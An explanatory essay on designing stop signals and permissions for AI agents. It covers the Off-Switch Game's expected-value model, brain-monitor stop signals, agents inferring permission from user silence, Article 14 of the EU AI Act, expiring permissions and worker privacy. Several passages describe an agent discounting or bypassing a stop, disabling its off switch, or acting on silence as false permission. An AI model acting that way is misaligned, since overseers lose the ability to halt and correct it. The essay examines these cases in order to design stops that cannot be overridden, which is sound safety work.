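An AI system's response to a stop depends on whether its designers treat the stop as a command or as evidence about what the person wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses the second approach with a simple model. A robot can carry out an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to decide whether to switch it off. The action is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth 0. The robot aims to maximise value for the person but has only an estimate of U. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a game of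 incomplete information, in which chance sets U and only the person knows its value.

Suppose an AI agent is about to delete some old files. Deleting them is worth 10 if the user no longer needs them and −10 if the user does, and the agent estimates a 60% chance that the user doesn't. Deleting them immediately has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the agent waits, a user who always chooses correctly will allow the deletion only if the files aren't needed, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 and the agent does best by leaving the off switch working.

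An agent benefits from waiting to see whether the user stops it when the agent is uncertain and the user has good judgement. An agent that was already certain would gain nothing by waiting, and would do worse if the user sometimes stopped a good action by mistake.

A noisy interface has the same effect as a user who makes mistakes. Let p be the probability that the action is good, s the share of bad actions that the stop signal blocks and f the share of good actions that it blocks by mistake. Waiting is then worth

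10p(1 − f) − 10(1 − p)(1 − s)

The table compares a deliberate signal that is 98.75% accurate, like the imagined keyword, with an unspoken signal that has the error rates Lopes-Dias and colleagues reported.

| Agent's choice | 60% sure the action is good | 95% sure the action is good |
|---|---|---|
| Act immediately | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a perfect stop signal | 6.0 | 9.5 |
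| Wait for a deliberate signal | 5.9 | 9.4 |
| Wait for an unspoken signal | 4.0 | 8.1 |

An agent that is 60% sure should wait even for the poor, unspoken signal. At 95%, waiting for a deliberate signal is still better than acting immediately, but acting immediately is better than waiting for an unspoken one. At that confidence, an agent that only maximised expected value would keep the stop button but bypass the brain monitor.

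The same difference appears after a stop arrives. If the agent was 95% sure that its action was good, an unspoken stop lowers that probability to 78%, so carrying on still has a positive expected value. A deliberate stop lowers it to 19%, so the agent halts.

A system that treats a stop as a command halts in both cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a 2016 model by Orseau and Armstrong that works more like this, with an off switch that forces the agent to change its behaviour. Treating stops as commands is safer when the agent is overconfident, because the 95% is the agent's own estimate and could be badly wrong. But the system then has to obey every false stop too. People can tolerate that from a button they occasionally knock, but not from a detector that raises about four false alarms a minute. If engineers sent both signals through the same channel, they would have good reason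 to let the software discount some stops, and it might then discount real ones from the button.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which discounting a stop command is right. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch, because a toddler cannot judge the driving. They add that this reasoning would not apply to an adult with a physical disability. But if half of the stop commands decoded from a diner's signals were false, a feeding robot's software could not easily distinguish an unreliable decoder from an unreliable diner, and it might learn to discount a competent adult's stop commands as if they came from a toddler.

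Their model also assumes that the off switch is the robot's only source of information about what the person wants. They warn that a robot with other sources might calculate that it would do better to disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide. Recordings of a supervisor's brain activity or pulse would be such a source. If a supervisor pressed "stop" and the monitor found no error response, the software could calculate that the press was probably an accident. Designers should therefore never let software use an unspoken signal as evidence against a deliberate stop.

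### Agents that infer permission

An AI agent working on a long task cannot ask about every step, and no instruction lists everything it covers, so the agent has to infer some of what the user permits. If a user tells it to clear out an inbox, it must decide whether that includes deleting unread messages from the user's manager. An inference becomes a false permission when the agent does something the user never agreed to.

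Silence is a particularly weak basis for inferring permission. Suppose an agent announces that it will email all of a company's clients in five minutes unless the user objects. The user would object to one in ten such emails, but sees only half of the announcements in time. Out of 100 announcements, the user objects to five and says nothing about 95, including five they would have objected to if they had seen them. The user therefore agrees in about 94.7% of the silent cases, which is below the 99% needed to justify sending the email if a false permission is 100 times as bad as a needless delay.

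An interface can treat a user's absence as a reason to pause. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent launched in January 2025, had a "watch mode" for sensitive sites such as email, which paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the page. This applies the stop-only rule to behaviour that a computer can detect without recording signals from the brain or body.

Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* treats shutdown as a command. It bars the company's models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). The models must also fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). The code is meant to guide development in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety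 concerns mount*).

Under a rule like this, the file-deleting agent would have to halt even if it were 95% sure that the user was making a mistake. The rule does not define which signals count as an order to shut down, so the interface's builders still have to decide. Obeying every stop also does not prevent false permissions, because an agent can still start things that nobody approved. The ban on hidden reasoning could help here. If an agent proceeded because the user had not objected, a reviewer could find that step in its reasoning and correct it.

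Jiang gives a reason to doubt that a brain-computer interface would solve the problem by letting people approve actions faster, citing a survey by Zheng and Meister of tasks that included typing, movement and memory. In all of them, people made the choices that affected the outcome at only about 10 bits a second. More electrodes could transmit a "yes" sooner and more reliably, but the supervisor would still need time to understand what they were approving.

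### The stop requirement in Article 14

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The design must also help the overseer stay aware of automation bias, which misled the drone operators.

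The requirement in Article 14 covers uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including many in recruitment, education, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. It also covers AI in certain regulated products that need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. A feeding robot would be covered only if it fell into one of these groups, and an office agent that drafts emails usually would not be covered. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so Article 14 would not protect the operator of a military drone.

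The Act's original timetable applied Article 14 to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Anyone relying on Article 14 should check which timetable applies to their system.

A "similar procedure" could plausibly include an attempted hand movement or an imagined keyword, because a person can use either to stop the system on purpose. A supervisor cannot produce a conflict detector's signal at will, so on this reading a company could add such a detector alongside a stop button but could not replace the button with it. If the detector inferred the supervisor's emotions, it could itself be a high-risk system and need human oversight.

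### An explicit stop that always works

The explicit stop should not depend on the AI model it controls. It can be a button that directly halts a robot's motors, or a control that revokes a software agent's passwords and network access. Both still work if the model has misinterpreted the situation or calculated that the stop was a mistake.

People press buttons by accident and sometimes stop things that were going well, and requiring a deliberate "yes" before the system restarts adds to the delay. For most tasks, these drawbacks are small compared with the benefit of being able to stop the system without having to argue for it.

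A way to withdraw permission that always works is harder to provide for someone who can communicate only through an implant. The nearest equivalent is the separate control signal that Sankaran and colleagues recommended, tested before each session. A carer with a separate button should also be present, since the man who spelled through an implant could spell intelligibly on only about one day in three.

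### Unspoken signals that only pause and ask

Letting unspoken signals trigger only a pause makes their errors much less harmful, but more checks still mean more needless pauses. Suppose an office agent takes 20 irreversible actions a day, such as sending payments, and a monitor checks the supervisor's EEG once before each. At Lopes-Dias and colleagues' false positive rate of 13.2%, the monitor would cause two or three needless pauses a day, which many people would accept.

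The wording of the question also matters, because a drone operator who has accepted the AI's label would probably answer "yes" to "Are you sure?". The interface could instead show the object again without the coloured sight, so the operator can judge it independently. If nobody answers, the system should stay paused, because otherwise it would be treating silence as permission.

A monitor might also perform differently once its output has consequences. Khajehnejad and colleagues explain that people adapt their brain activity to a decoder's behaviour, and that delayed or inconsistent feedback can make control worse. Baker and colleagues' participants received no feedback from the classifier, so only a live test could show whether the same signals persist when a supervisor sees the system pause and wonders what it has detected.

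### Permissions that expire

A permission can end automatically after a set time, a number of actions or a change in the task. For example, a user could let an agent send up to ten invoices to existing customers before five o'clock. An eleventh invoice, or one to a new customer, would need new permission. This protects users who forget what they approved, and it requires no sensors.

Short time limits on approvals create more requests, and people who receive too many may approve them without reading, much as the nurses responded more slowly after many unnecessary alarms. Setting limits by risk would be better than using one timer for everything. An agent might search files all day on one approval but need a new one for each payment.

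A permission can also run out halfway through an action. The system then needs authority to reach a safe stopping point, for example by completing a payment it has already started, but not to begin another.

### A safe state when the signal is lost

An interface has to distinguish between finding no objection and having no usable signal. If an electrode falls off, the software may report no sign of conflict because it has stopped receiving data. The feeding robot that halts after half a second without an "all clear" message avoids this mistake by treating a lost connection as a fault.

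Gradual changes are harder to catch than sudden ones. A disconnected headset is obvious, but a decoder that has slowly stopped matching its user's brain signals can keep producing normal-looking output, so the mismatch may go unnoticed until somebody tests it.

The right response depends on which signal has failed. If the stop button fails, the system should move to a safe state, because nobody can reliably interrupt it. If only the brain monitor fails, the supervisor can still press the button, so the system could continue but ask questions more often. Reaching a safe state may take a moment. For example, a software agent that freezes halfway through updating a database could leave the database unusable, so the agent should finish or undo the update and then wait.

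### Limits on employers' access to recordings

Many people supervise AI at work, and the EEG that might reveal a missed error could also reveal fatigue or wandering attention. An employer could use a log of conflict signals to identify workers who doubt the company's AI. The EU's ban on inferring emotions at work and California's new law on neural data would restrict this, but both have exceptions for safety, and an employer would probably cite safety as the reason for monitoring supervisors.

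Recordings like those in the drone experiment could also be used against operators. If an operator made a fatal mistake and the recording seemed to show that their brain had registered the target correctly, an employer might argue that the operator "knew" the right answer. The experiment would not support that argument, because the people who accepted the wrong label may never have been aware of the conflict. A rule against using the recordings for discipline or performance reviews would protect workers from this argument.

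Processing the EEG on the device would keep the recordings from the employer, but a request to pause would still reveal something about the worker if it included their name. Managers should see only team totals, and only for teams large enough that no individual can be identified. If the device keeps a short encrypted recording for accident investigations, an independent body could hold it and release it under rules the workers agreed to beforehand.

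Workers should also be able to refuse a brain-monitoring headset without losing pay or shifts. That is realistic only if the oversight interface works without the headset, so an employer should have to show that the explicit stop is adequate on its own before offering anyone a headset.
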